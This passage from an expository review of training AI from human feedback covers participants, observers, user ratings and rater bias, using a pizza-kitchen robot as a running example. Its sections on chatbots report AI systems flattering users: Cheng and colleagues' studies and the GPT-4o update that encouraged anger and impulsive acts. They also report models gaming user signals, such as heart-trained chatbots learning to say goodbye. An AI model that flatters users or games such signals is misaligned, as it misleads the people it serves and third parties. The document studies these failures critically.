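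That figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, the models had to choose between two verdicts, and picking one at random would have cleared the writer about as often. The results for open-ended questions about personal problems are more convincing. There, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48% more often than human advisers did.

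Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how flattery affects the person receiving it. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four posts that Reddit readers had condemned, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

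The table gives the difference that a flattering AI made compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales:

| What people rated | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

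Participants who imagined being in a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

The experiments have two important gaps. First, they had no neutral AI, so people may have been reacting against harsh criticism as much as they were enjoying flattery. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Second, no outsider judged who was right in the real conflicts. Some of those 800 people may have been in the right, in which case the critical AI misled them.

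Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help fill the first gap by including an AI with no special instructions. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of four personas: ordinary, mildly flattering, strongly flattering, or "objective", which put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

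In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of an AI. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the results suggest that pushback lowers people's ratings of an AI more than extra flattery raises them.

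Those people were discussing questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard, and the accuracy figures came from a separate test, so it would be a stretch to conclude that they disliked accuracy. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so anyone who rated only those emails would have had little reason to prefer one version to another.

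The wording of the question also matters, because a company that asks users whether they enjoyed a conversation will train a different chatbot from one that asks whether they learned anything. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot affirmed their views enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more.

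Cheng and colleagues' statistics for real conflicts imply that if we randomly picked one person who had talked to the flattering AI and one who had talked to the critical AI, the first would rate their AI's replies higher about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. If comparisons split the same way, an AI that sided with users half the time before training would do so about 97% of the time after training with λ = 0.1.

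### What OpenAI learned from thumbs-up ratings

Developers train commercial chatbots on several rewards at once, which usually limits the influence of user ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that gave those ratings more influence. The updated model, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

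The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the ratings reward alone. The chatbot's memory of past conversations may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

User opinion affected both the training of the update and the decision to release it. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. The company followed the users' opinion and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

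The testers had talked to the model themselves, so they weren't strictly observers. But their job was to judge it against OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy, and they weren't looking for it to take their side in a personal problem.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery eventually disappoints the user, for example when a business plan the chatbot praised fails, but not if the user never learns that the praise was undeserved or if the mistake harms someone else instead.

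### Whose preference should count

The participant's preference could be a reasonable target. The cook spends eight hours a day beside the robot, and comfort at work is worth something even if the kitchen makes no more pizzas. Observers can't feel what it is like to work with the robot, so a reward based only on their feedback will tend to leave comfort out. Cooks may also stop using a robot they hate, even if it scores well.

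The opposing view is that approval is only a rough and sometimes misleading sign of what is good for people. Users may approve because they misjudge the result, as the crossword players misjudged how much their AI had helped. They may also approve of something that hurts a customer or friend who wasn't asked for a rating. On this view, designers should treat the difference between approval and results as a bias to remove.

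Bottom-Feeder is a good test because, when there were few targets, it was popular but lowered the team's score. The game displayed that score throughout, so the people who preferred Bottom-Feeder weren't obviously mistaken about the result. They gave up some points for a more pleasant game, and no one else was worse off. It's hard to see why a designer should overrule them unless the AI's purpose is to get the highest score.

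A restaurant is different because other people depend on the pizzas. Suppose a considerate robot improves the cook's evening by 1 point compared with a pushy one, but gets fewer pizzas out. Each lost pizza costs everyone together 0.6 points, of which the cook feels only 0.1. The table shows how much better or worse the considerate robot looks, depending on what the reward counts:

| Pizzas lost in an evening | Cook's ratings | Observer who counts only pizzas | Everyone's interests, including the cook's comfort |
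|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 | −0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | −1.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

The considerate robot is the better choice if it loses one pizza, but not if it loses two. In both cases, the cook rates it as the better choice and the observer rates it as the worse one. Both raters are accurate about what they count, but someone has to decide how many lost pizzas to accept for the cook's comfort.

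The argument for following participants' feedback is much weaker when their approval depends on a false belief. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of an AI. A highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did worse. Most didn't notice the sycophancy. They wanted a working program, so if they approved of the AI because they thought it was helping, overruling their approval would serve their own goal.

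One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the person would still approve if they knew the facts. Someone who likes Bottom-Feeder can look at the score and still like it, but a novice who learns that the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis will probably be less pleased. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people might stop liking flattery once they recognize it, as they would with an insincere friend. In their experiments, people called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

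Some users notice when an AI flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects reports from ChatGPT users who caught it by asking about things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing, or by comparing its answers with other sources. The reports come only from people who noticed the sycophancy, so they don't show how many others miss it. Asking about things they already know also works poorly for the questions people most need help with, because they can't answer those themselves.

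An outside observer may notice what the user misses. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that bystanders may ridicule flattery between people, but hardly anyone besides the user sees what a chatbot says. An observer who reads the conversation can provide some of the scepticism that bystanders would. The observer can also be wrong about what the user wants. Someone grieving may know that a chatbot is being kind rather than impartial, and prefer it that way.

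A user's approval can harm someone else even when the user knows the facts. Suppose a user learns that the chatbot was flattering them, but still likes it and still refuses to apologise to a friend they treated badly. The user's approval is now well informed, but the friend is no better off. Outside judges can consider the friend's side, as the Reddit readers did when they condemned the writers of those posts. But those readers had only the writer's account, so they may have missed something the other person would have told them.

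## Training collaborative AI from each source

After deciding whose feedback to use, a developer still has to turn it into a reward. The methods differ because the sources provide different data. A cook provides button presses and a record of who did what, an annotator marks a video, and a chatbot's users occasionally leave a heart or a complaint.

### One set of weights for the cook and the robot

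The method that Candon and colleagues tested in their pizza kitchen starts from a reward with two parts:

R = R_goal + γR_pref

R_goal covers progress towards the finished pizza, which the robot knows because it knows the order. R_pref covers how the person wants the work to go, and γ sets how much that matters compared with the goal. The robot has to learn R_pref, which has this form:

R_pref = w · (φ_R + φ_H)

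Here φ_R and φ_H describe the robot's action and the person's action as lists of features, and w gives each feature a weight. The experiment used eight features, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many could be on the shared workspace. Because the same w applies to both partners, a cook who puts cheese on before sauce provides evidence about which ingredient the robot should fetch first.

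The program turns each piece of feedback into a choice. When the cook acts, it counts that action as accepted and everything else the cook could have done at that moment as rejected. When the cook presses "acceptable", it accepts the robot's action and rejects the robot's alternatives. "Unacceptable" does the reverse. The program then looks for the w that makes all these choices most probable:

L(w) = product over all feedback of (sum of B over accepted actions) / (sum of B over all available actions)

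where B = exp(β(R_goal + γw·φ)) for each action. This extends the Bradley-Terry rule to more than two options. The program uses one β for the person's own actions and another for button presses.

To find the best w, the program moves it in small steps. Each piece of feedback pushes w by

βγ × (average features of accepted actions − average features of all available actions)

with each average weighted by B. To do one step by hand, suppose there is only one feature, which is 1 for an action that puts cheese before sauce and 0 for any other. Suppose also that w starts at 0, β and γ are 1, and all the options are equally good for the pizza.

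The robot could fetch cheese, sauce or mushrooms. It fetches the sauce, and the cook presses "unacceptable". The accepted alternatives, cheese and mushrooms, have an average feature value of 1/2, while all three options average 1/3. The push is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Later, cheese and sauce are both on the table and the cook puts the cheese on first. The accepted action has a value of 1 and the two options average 1/2, so the push is 1/2. With a step size of 1:

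w = 0 + 1/6 + 1/2 ≈ 0.67

The program now estimates a 66% chance that the cook will put cheese on first, up from 50%, and a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action will fetch the cheese first next time. The real program takes many such steps, each using all the feedback so far.

In this example, the cook's action counted three times as much as the button press. The press ruled out the sauce but didn't show whether the cook wanted cheese or mushrooms. If the robot had brought cheese and the cook had pressed "acceptable", the press would have given a push of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, more than the action gave.

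### Simulated cooks and real ones

Candon and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people, who made ten pizzas each with the robot, and then on 21 real people, who made three each. The error in the table is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. The last column shows how often a robot using the learned weights would have chosen an action that could not be the best one given the person's preferences.

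| Feedback used | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Wrong robot actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

In simulation, combining the two kinds of feedback was clearly better than using either alone. But the simulated people pressed a button after every robot action, never pressed the wrong one, and chose their own actions by the same rule the program assumed. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

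The results with real people showed a similar trend, but the differences in error between the three kinds of feedback were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not test any two of them against each other. The robot took slightly fewer wrong actions using the person's actions alone than using both kinds of feedback together, although with 21 people that could easily be chance. The robot's reminders may also have affected the button presses, since Coroiu and colleagues found that prompted feedback was a poorer guide to how people felt than volunteered feedback.

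The researchers knew the true weights because each person had picked a preference from a list before starting. People following a rule they have just chosen may be more consistent than people cooking to their ordinary tastes. The learning also took place afterwards, on recorded data, so no participant worked with a robot that had learned what they wanted.

### Haste, habit and mistakes

Using actions as feedback depends on the cook acting on their preferences. The program can handle ordinary mistakes if its model allows for them. Suppose a cook wants to put the cheese on first and does so nine times in ten. If the model sets β to 10 instead of 1, which assumes fewer mistakes, the fitted weight for this preference is ten times smaller and might be outweighed by a minor workspace preference learned from button presses.

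The simulations by Candon and colleagues support this. Errors rose when the program used the wrong value of β, which measures how reliably people's actions follow their preferences, and they rose most when it used β = 10 for people whose true β was 1. Ghosal and colleagues had also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

Haste is worse because it can bias every action in the same direction. Suppose the same cook makes 40 pizzas in quiet periods and puts the cheese on first for 36 of them. In a rush, the cook makes another 60 and grabs whichever container is nearer. The robot usually fetches sauce first, so the cheese is nearer for only 12 of them. The cook therefore puts cheese on first for 48 pizzas out of 100, and the fitted weight is ln(48/52) = −0.08, which represents a slight preference for sauce first.

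A robot that always takes the highest-scoring action will then fetch sauce first every time. The cheese is therefore never nearer during the next rush, and the cook puts it on first for only 36 of the next 100 pizzas. Those pizzas alone would give a weight of ln(36/64) = −0.58. The robot is now learning from the effects of its own behaviour, so the cook's actions seem to confirm its mistake.

Habits cause a different problem because they are consistent. A cook who trained in a tiny kitchen may keep only one container on the table without thinking about it. The program would infer a strong preference from this and, because the cook and the robot share weights, the robot would hold ingredients back. The cook might be happier with four within reach. The cook could correct the robot by pressing a button, but only if it occurs to them that the robot could work differently.

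The program also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate value. A cook who puts the cheese back to make room for the next order could look like someone who doesn't want cheese. Candon and colleagues say that tasks with delayed rewards would need a version of the method that accounts for later rewards.

### Which jobs a partner wants

People also have preferences about which part of the work they do themselves. Someone unloading a dishwasher with a robot may want to handle the glasses and leave the cutlery to the robot. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) describes a robot that learns these preferences from what its partner does. The team's reward is the sum of a term for finishing the task, a term for the jobs the person likes doing, and a term for the jobs that suit the robot. The robot has to learn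 only the second term.

The robot keeps a list of possible preferences and updates their probabilities after each action. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a cook prefers making dough and a 50% probability that they prefer adding toppings, and the preferred job is worth 2 points more to the cook. With β = 1, a cook who prefers dough picks it 88% of the time, and one who prefers toppings picks dough 12% of the time. If the cook picks dough once, the probability that they prefer it rises from 50% to 88%. If they pick dough again, the probability rises to 98%.

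To calculate how likely each action is, the robot also needs to know what the person expects from it. Zhao and colleagues assumed that people expect the robot to make the best matching move. Someone who takes one end of a heavy box, for example, expects the robot to take the other.

In simulated clean-up tasks, the method beat the alternatives with partners who thought this way, and also with perfectly rational partners who expected the robot to act at random. When partners chose actions to teach the robot, the method did worse than a rival method that assumed they would.

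Five people then tried four robots in a pilot study. In the last round, teams earned 72% of the best possible reward with the basic version of the method, and 86% with a version that also steered towards situations where the person's next choice would be informative. They earned 62% with a robot that learned a single reward for the whole team, and 48% with the one that expected people to teach it. Five people are too few to rank the methods, but the 48% result is weak evidence that people busy with a task don't choose their actions to teach the robot.

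Unlike the pizza method, this one learns only what people want to do themselves. A cook who likes making dough but hates how the robot slams down the tubs could express only the first preference.

### Marks on recorded episodes

DeepMind used observers on a much larger scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). In a simulated house, a person asked questions or gave instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. An AI agent that had learned by imitating people's play tried to answer or do as asked.

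Raters later watched recordings from the agent's point of view and marked the moments when the agent got closer to doing what the person had asked or further from it. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, usually with one rater per episode.

Two free-form episodes are hard to compare, so the researchers compared moments within the same episode. The later moment counted as preferred if a rater marked progress between the two, and the earlier one if the rater marked a mistake. The researchers trained a neural network on these preferences to give each moment a score U, using the Bradley-Terry rule with U in place of the reward.

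The agent's reward at each step was the change in U. In the pizza kitchen, U might be 0 while the cook waits for cheese, fall to −1 when the robot picks up mushrooms, return to 0 when it puts them back, and reach 1 when it brings the cheese. The rewards of −1, +1 and +1 add up to 1, the same as for fetching the cheese directly. The robot therefore gains nothing by making a mistake and correcting it, as long as the network gives the same score before the mistake and after the correction.

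To train the new agent, the researchers put it in the same starting situation and let it act freely while they replayed the person's recorded instructions and movements. This method needs no live partner, but a recording can't answer questions or react to what the agent does. This would be a serious problem in a kitchen, where a recorded cook would keep reaching for cheese the robot hadn't brought. It mattered less in this house because the person mostly gave instructions and the agent did the work.

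In live tests, people who gave the agent instructions judged that it succeeded 89% of the time, or 93% of the rate for humans in the same role. It did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation. Training on observers' marks thus produced an agent that participants also rated as better. The task probably helped, since an observer who hears an instruction can usually see whether the agent followed it.

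Abramson and colleagues also repeated the process twice for building towers, collecting new episodes and marks each time. The agent improved in both rounds, and by the second it scored higher than people on the researchers' test. The researchers warn that a reward learned this way is useful only for behaviour similar to what the raters saw, so raters have to mark new recordings as the agent changes.

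Raters may also focus on immediately visible progress. For example, a robot may have to take other tubs out of the fridge to reach the cheese at the back. If raters keep marking that step as a mistake, they would train the robot not to do it, and it would never reach the cheese.

### Hearts from users

Companies that run chatbots can collect feedback from millions of users without hiring anyone to give it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test of what user feedback adds to annotators' judgments. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety learned from annotators, and for two of them added a reward for answers likely to get a heart emoji from the user.

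Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart, to predict which messages would get one. They then gave this prediction a small or a larger weight in training and tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
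|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators only | 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain, 28%, amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain and could be from about 1% to 19%. Gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The word "bye" became more common because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The heart-trained versions therefore learned to end conversations, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye while the user was still typing.

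The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from a model of annotators' preferences. It shows that training on users' hearts produced answers that annotators would like less. Users might have found those answers just as useful. However, the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones, which is some reason to trust the annotators' judgment more.

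Another team at Meta was more cautious with user signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' preferences. The team used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to help choose which sample answers to train on.

One of their reasons was that users tend to give no feedback on a clarifying question and then reward the answer it made possible. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore learns to prefer long answers to useful questions. A kitchen robot trained this way might stop asking which cheese the cook wants. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by activity, so a model could predict a thumbs-up by recognising romantic role-play, without judging the reply.

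Seven of the eight versions the team tested after launch increased how much people used the characters. Annotators' preferences can therefore be good enough to produce a chatbot that users talk to more, though that isn't necessarily good for them. The team did not test the same chatbot with users' signals as the main reward.

Nie and colleagues also trained on feedback from both participants and observers. Some annotators read an existing conversation and compared two possible replies, while others chatted with the character themselves and compared replies as they went. The final reward model predicted the readers' choices 74.6% of the time and the chatters' choices 65.0% of the time. The chatters' choices may have been less consistent, or may have depended on things that the text doesn't show. The two groups also judged different conversations, so the gap shows only that the readers' feedback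 was easier for the model to learn, not that it was better.

### Complaints from users

Users put much more information into words than into emojis. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% of messages were praise.

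The method uses a language model to rewrite the answer the user complained about, based on the complaint. It then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, so an ordinary follow-up message serves as a correction. It also adds a summary of what the user seemed to want in earlier conversations.

Jin and colleagues trained one model on new answers written using the users' complaints and another on new answers written without them. An AI judge, acting as the user, compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the one trained without complaints won 46.3%, and the one trained with them won 52.0%. The complaints therefore accounted for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. The study did not compare the complaints with new judgments from hired annotators.

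The raw complaints also helped little until the researchers filtered them. Without a separate reward model to discard bad rewrites and low-quality conversations, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Some users contradicted their earlier requests, and others asked for something harmful.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found more mixed results. Training a model on what users had complained about improved its performance on short questions written for a test, but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was even riskier to use, because the researchers found examples of users praising a chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests or encouraging it to break its rules.

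One comparison shows why an observer may undervalue this kind of feedback. A stronger model either rewrote a disappointing answer using the user's complaint or wrote a new one from the original question. A reward model preferred the rewrite 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. Without the complaint, a judge can't know what the user found missing, so the rewrite may look oddly narrow.

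### Cost, coverage and delay

| | Person in the joint task | Observer with recordings | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Some attention for button presses, none for ordinary actions | Paid time for every judgment | Little per signal, but it takes a very large number of users |
| Coverage | Every action, plus occasional presses | Any recorded moment that someone is paid to watch | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages, feedback in about a quarter of users' messages |
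| Delay | Seconds | Until a rater has watched the recording | From seconds to the end of the conversation |

DeepMind's episodes add up to more than 30,000 hours of recordings. Raters could skip through them, but their time still cost money. One way to save money is to hire fewer raters per item. Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per comparison did about as well as those trained only on comparisons where three annotators agreed. For testing, though, the labels all three agreed on were much better at showing whether a model had improved.

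Observers' labels also go out of date. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on later batches of judgments, accuracy was roughly 55 to 60% for readers' choices and 50 to 55% for chatters' choices, not much better than guessing. Accuracy rose again after training on the new batch. A restaurant chain that hired observers would probably have to pay them for new labels whenever its robots changed.

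Users' reactions cost less but are too rare to train most robots. At one heart per thousand messages, it takes 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 hearts that Han and colleagues used. If cooks praised a robot at the same rate, and it fetched 500 ingredients a night, collecting that many reactions would take more than 500 years. Follow-up complaints are far more common, but programs can miss them. In conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback.

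Implicit feedback also misses answers that users like but do nothing with. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users copy an answer only if they like it and bother to act. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's recipes and copy half of those, but like 90% of its explanations and copy only 5% of those. They copy 40% of all the recipes and 4.5% of all the explanations, so a program that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will strongly favour recipes, although users like the explanations more.

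A cook's own actions provide feedback with fewer gaps and almost immediately, so they suit a robot that has to adapt during a shift. But they cover only situations that arise while the cook works with that robot. If the robot never brings the cheese first, the cook has no chance to show what they would do with it.

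## Correcting and combining the two sources

A restaurant chain that collects feedback from both cooks and observers can't easily use each group's feedback to correct the other's, because it can't tell from a disagreement which group is wrong, even if the same disagreement keeps recurring.

### Two ratings and three unknowns

A simple model treats each rating as the true quality of the AI's behaviour plus a bias that depends on the rater's position:

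participants' average rating = Q + b_P

observers' average rating = Q + b_O

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) lists additive biases like these as a common simplifying assumption about raters, along with models in which raters also stretch or compress the scale. Subtracting one line from the other removes Q and leaves b_P − b_O, so we can learn only the difference between the two sources' biases.

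Suppose that after failures, cooks give a robot 2 out of 5 on average, and observers give the same episodes 3. Many explanations fit:

| True quality | Cooks' bias | Observers' bias | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | Harsh cooks |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | Lenient observers |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Some of each |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | Both harsh |

Averaging the two ratings gives 2.5, which is right only if the biases are equal and opposite. A million more ratings would make the 2 and the 3 more precise, but wouldn't help us choose between the rows.

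Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for language models that compare answers and tend to prefer wordy ones. Adding a term for wordiness to the Bradley-Terry rule doesn't solve the problem, because the term can't be estimated from the choices alone. In the kitchen, the equivalent of wordiness might be a robot beeping after every fetch. Raters then compare Q + cx for each behaviour, where x is 1 if the robot beeps and 0 if it doesn't, and c is how much the raters like beeping. If we raise Q by 1 for every behaviour with a beep and lower c by 1, all the predicted choices stay the same. If cooks and observers like beeping to different degrees, we can estimate the difference from their choices, but not how much either group likes it.

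Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons but gained no information about how to separate quality from bias. The program still produced a "debiased" score, but only because it assumed that wordy answers were no better than short ones. On answers written so that this assumption held, the correction helped five cheap, biased judges find more of the best answers. On a set of real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, it lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

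### The same behaviour with two endings

Xu and colleagues tested a solution in which judges see the same content in a short version and a wordy one. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so a consistent preference for one measures the bias.

To measure outcome bias, an experimenter can hold the robot's behaviour fixed and assign success or failure at random. The robot follows a script, and after its last action a coin toss decides whether the oven finishes the pizza on time. Cooks rate the robot, and observers rate recordings of the same shifts, including the endings. Suppose cooks' ratings are 0.8 lower on average after a failure, and observers' are 0.5 lower. Because the robot did the same thing either way, these differences are the two groups' outcome effects.

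If the same effects apply to the ratings of 2 and 3, removing them gives 2.8 for the cooks and 3.5 for the observers. Outcome effects explain 0.3 of the one-point gap. The other 0.7 might be because the cooks resented waiting or because the observers missed a spill, and the experiment can't show which.

A bias that remains after correction harms reward learning if it favours some behaviours over others, but not if it is the same for every behaviour, because only differences between rewards matter. For example, observers who can't feel a kitchen robot brush past the cook's elbow will overrate robots that work too close to the cook.

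The ending must not reveal anything about the robot's judgment, unlike the message about quicksand in the military mission. The coin toss should come last, because an early failure could change how the cook works with the robot. An experiment with late pizzas may not predict how people would rate a robot after someone burns a hand.

Comparing cooks with observers also takes many people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the experimenter would need about 25 cooks per ending for an 80% chance of detecting the drop of 0.8, and about 63 observers per ending for the same chance of detecting the drop of 0.5. But the experimenter would need about 350 people in each of the four groups to show that one drop is larger than the other.

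### Trusted cases

Developers can also supply the missing information by including some cases where they already know the right answer, such as a shift in which the robot fetched the wrong ingredient on purpose. Xu and colleagues corrected a judge's scores only if the corrected scores agreed with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores did.

With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 trusted comparisons, it approved a helpful correction only 59% of the time. The judges were all language models. The developer of a kitchen robot could get trusted answers about spills and wrong ingredients, but could hardly get them about whether the robot was pleasant to work with.

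Trusted cases may show how large a bias tends to be without showing its direction for a new behaviour, so the developer can't subtract it. The best weight for each source then depends on the amount of data, because averaging more ratings reduces noise but not bias. Suppose that cooks' ratings are unbiased and each has a variance of 1. A panel of five observers has a variance of only 0.2, but its ratings for a given kind of behaviour are all off by 0.5 in the same unknown direction. For one shift, the expected squared error is 1 for the cook and 0.5² + 0.2 = 0.45 for the panel, and the best weighted average gives the cook's rating 31% of the weight. When ratings are averaged over 100 similar shifts, the errors fall to 0.01 and 0.252, and the cooks' ratings should get 96%.

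### Strict raters and noisy raters

Some differences between raters are easier to correct. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's judgments and fits a line for each person that converts the model's score into that person's rating. A strict rater has a lower line, and someone who uses the whole scale has a steeper one. For people with few ratings, the method moves the line towards the average. If raters' strictness has a variance of 0.25 and a single rating has a noise variance of 1, a rater's own average gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 1/4) = 50% after four ratings and 75% after twelve.

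Among 1,394 people who had rated chatbots, this reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.58%, compared with using one line for everybody. But it did not improve predictions of which answer a person would prefer, which were right 68.34% of the time either way. We should expect this, since moving or stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the things on it.

The method therefore makes it easier to pool scores from a strict cook and a lenient observer, but it can't correct a cook who is strict only after failures. *Rating the Raters* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing that adds a separate strictness term for particular items, which could include failed orders. This term can show where two groups disagree, but not which group is right.

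Cooks and observers also differ in how consistently they choose, so each group needs its own β. Each kind of feedback may need its own too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) found that similar amounts of noise affected some kinds of feedback more than others when training a simulated running robot.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking people to give feedback for a known goal. For instance, a developer could ask raters to judge the next few comparisons only by the number of containers on the table. Suppose two behaviours differ by 1 point on this measure. If a cook picks the better one 80% of the time, the cook's β is ln(80/20) = 1.39. If an observer does so 95% of the time, the observer's β is ln(95/5) = 2.94. The information in a close comparison grows with the square of β, so one such choice by this observer provides about four and a half times as much information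 as one by the cook.

In their small test with real people, the gain from fitting β was especially large when the program could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. This may be because, as in their simulations, demonstrations are more informative when people are reliable, and comparisons when they are not. To get feedback from a cook in a rush, a program should therefore ask an easy either/or question.

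Horter and colleagues set β separately for each judgment and reported a much larger gain on their artificial labels. Their models answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with about 2% for models trained on the same misleading labels with a fixed β. But the method barely helped when the language model that set β couldn't recognise the kind of bias in the labels.

One β per person isn't enough if their workload changes during the evening. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises models that give each annotator a single fixed number for all contexts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β depend on context and learns it together with the reward, alternating between updates to each. Measuring a rushed cook's β directly would be hard, because a developer would have to test cooks when they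 have the least time for it.

Using a separate β for each group corrects for noise but not for bias. Noise moves preferences towards 50:50 but never past it, so if, over many comparisons, cooks choose the robot that keeps its distance 70% of the time and observers choose the one that works closer 60% of the time, no two positive values of β can fit both groups to a single reward. A rater with a high β can also be wrong. An observer who can't see the fridge may choose the rushed fetch very consistently, and a program that gives more weight to consistent raters will give more weight to that mistake.

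### Hiding the ending

Preventing a bias may be better than estimating it. Observers can't show outcome bias if their clips stop before the order goes out. But when the clip doesn't show everything the robot did, such as whether it read the ticket, they also lose evidence they could have inferred from the outcome. The die game gives weak evidence that hiding the result also makes people pay more attention to the decision, but nobody seems to have tested this on feedback for training a robot.

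Raters who know the ending may be able to ignore it if asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew what had happened put the probability of that outcome at 59% on average. When asked to judge as if they didn't know, they lowered it to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual effect of knowing the outcome. This is more encouraging than the result of the vehicle game, in which asking about decision-making hardly changed people's choices. But estimating a probability isn't the same as judging a decision, and stopping the clip early doesn't depend on the raters' self-control.

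Cooks can't avoid learning the outcome, so they need a different remedy. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and found that a harmful outcome made the harm seem more probable in retrospect, which affected how people assigned responsibility. Among the remedies they tested, giving people an expert's estimate of the probability and asking them to imagine the other outcome looked promising. A developer could tell cooks that the robot's short cut causes a collision once in 200 crossings. This probably won't remove all of the bias, since the people who judged the bypass operation knew its risk and still showed outcome bias.

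### Cooks who watch a replay

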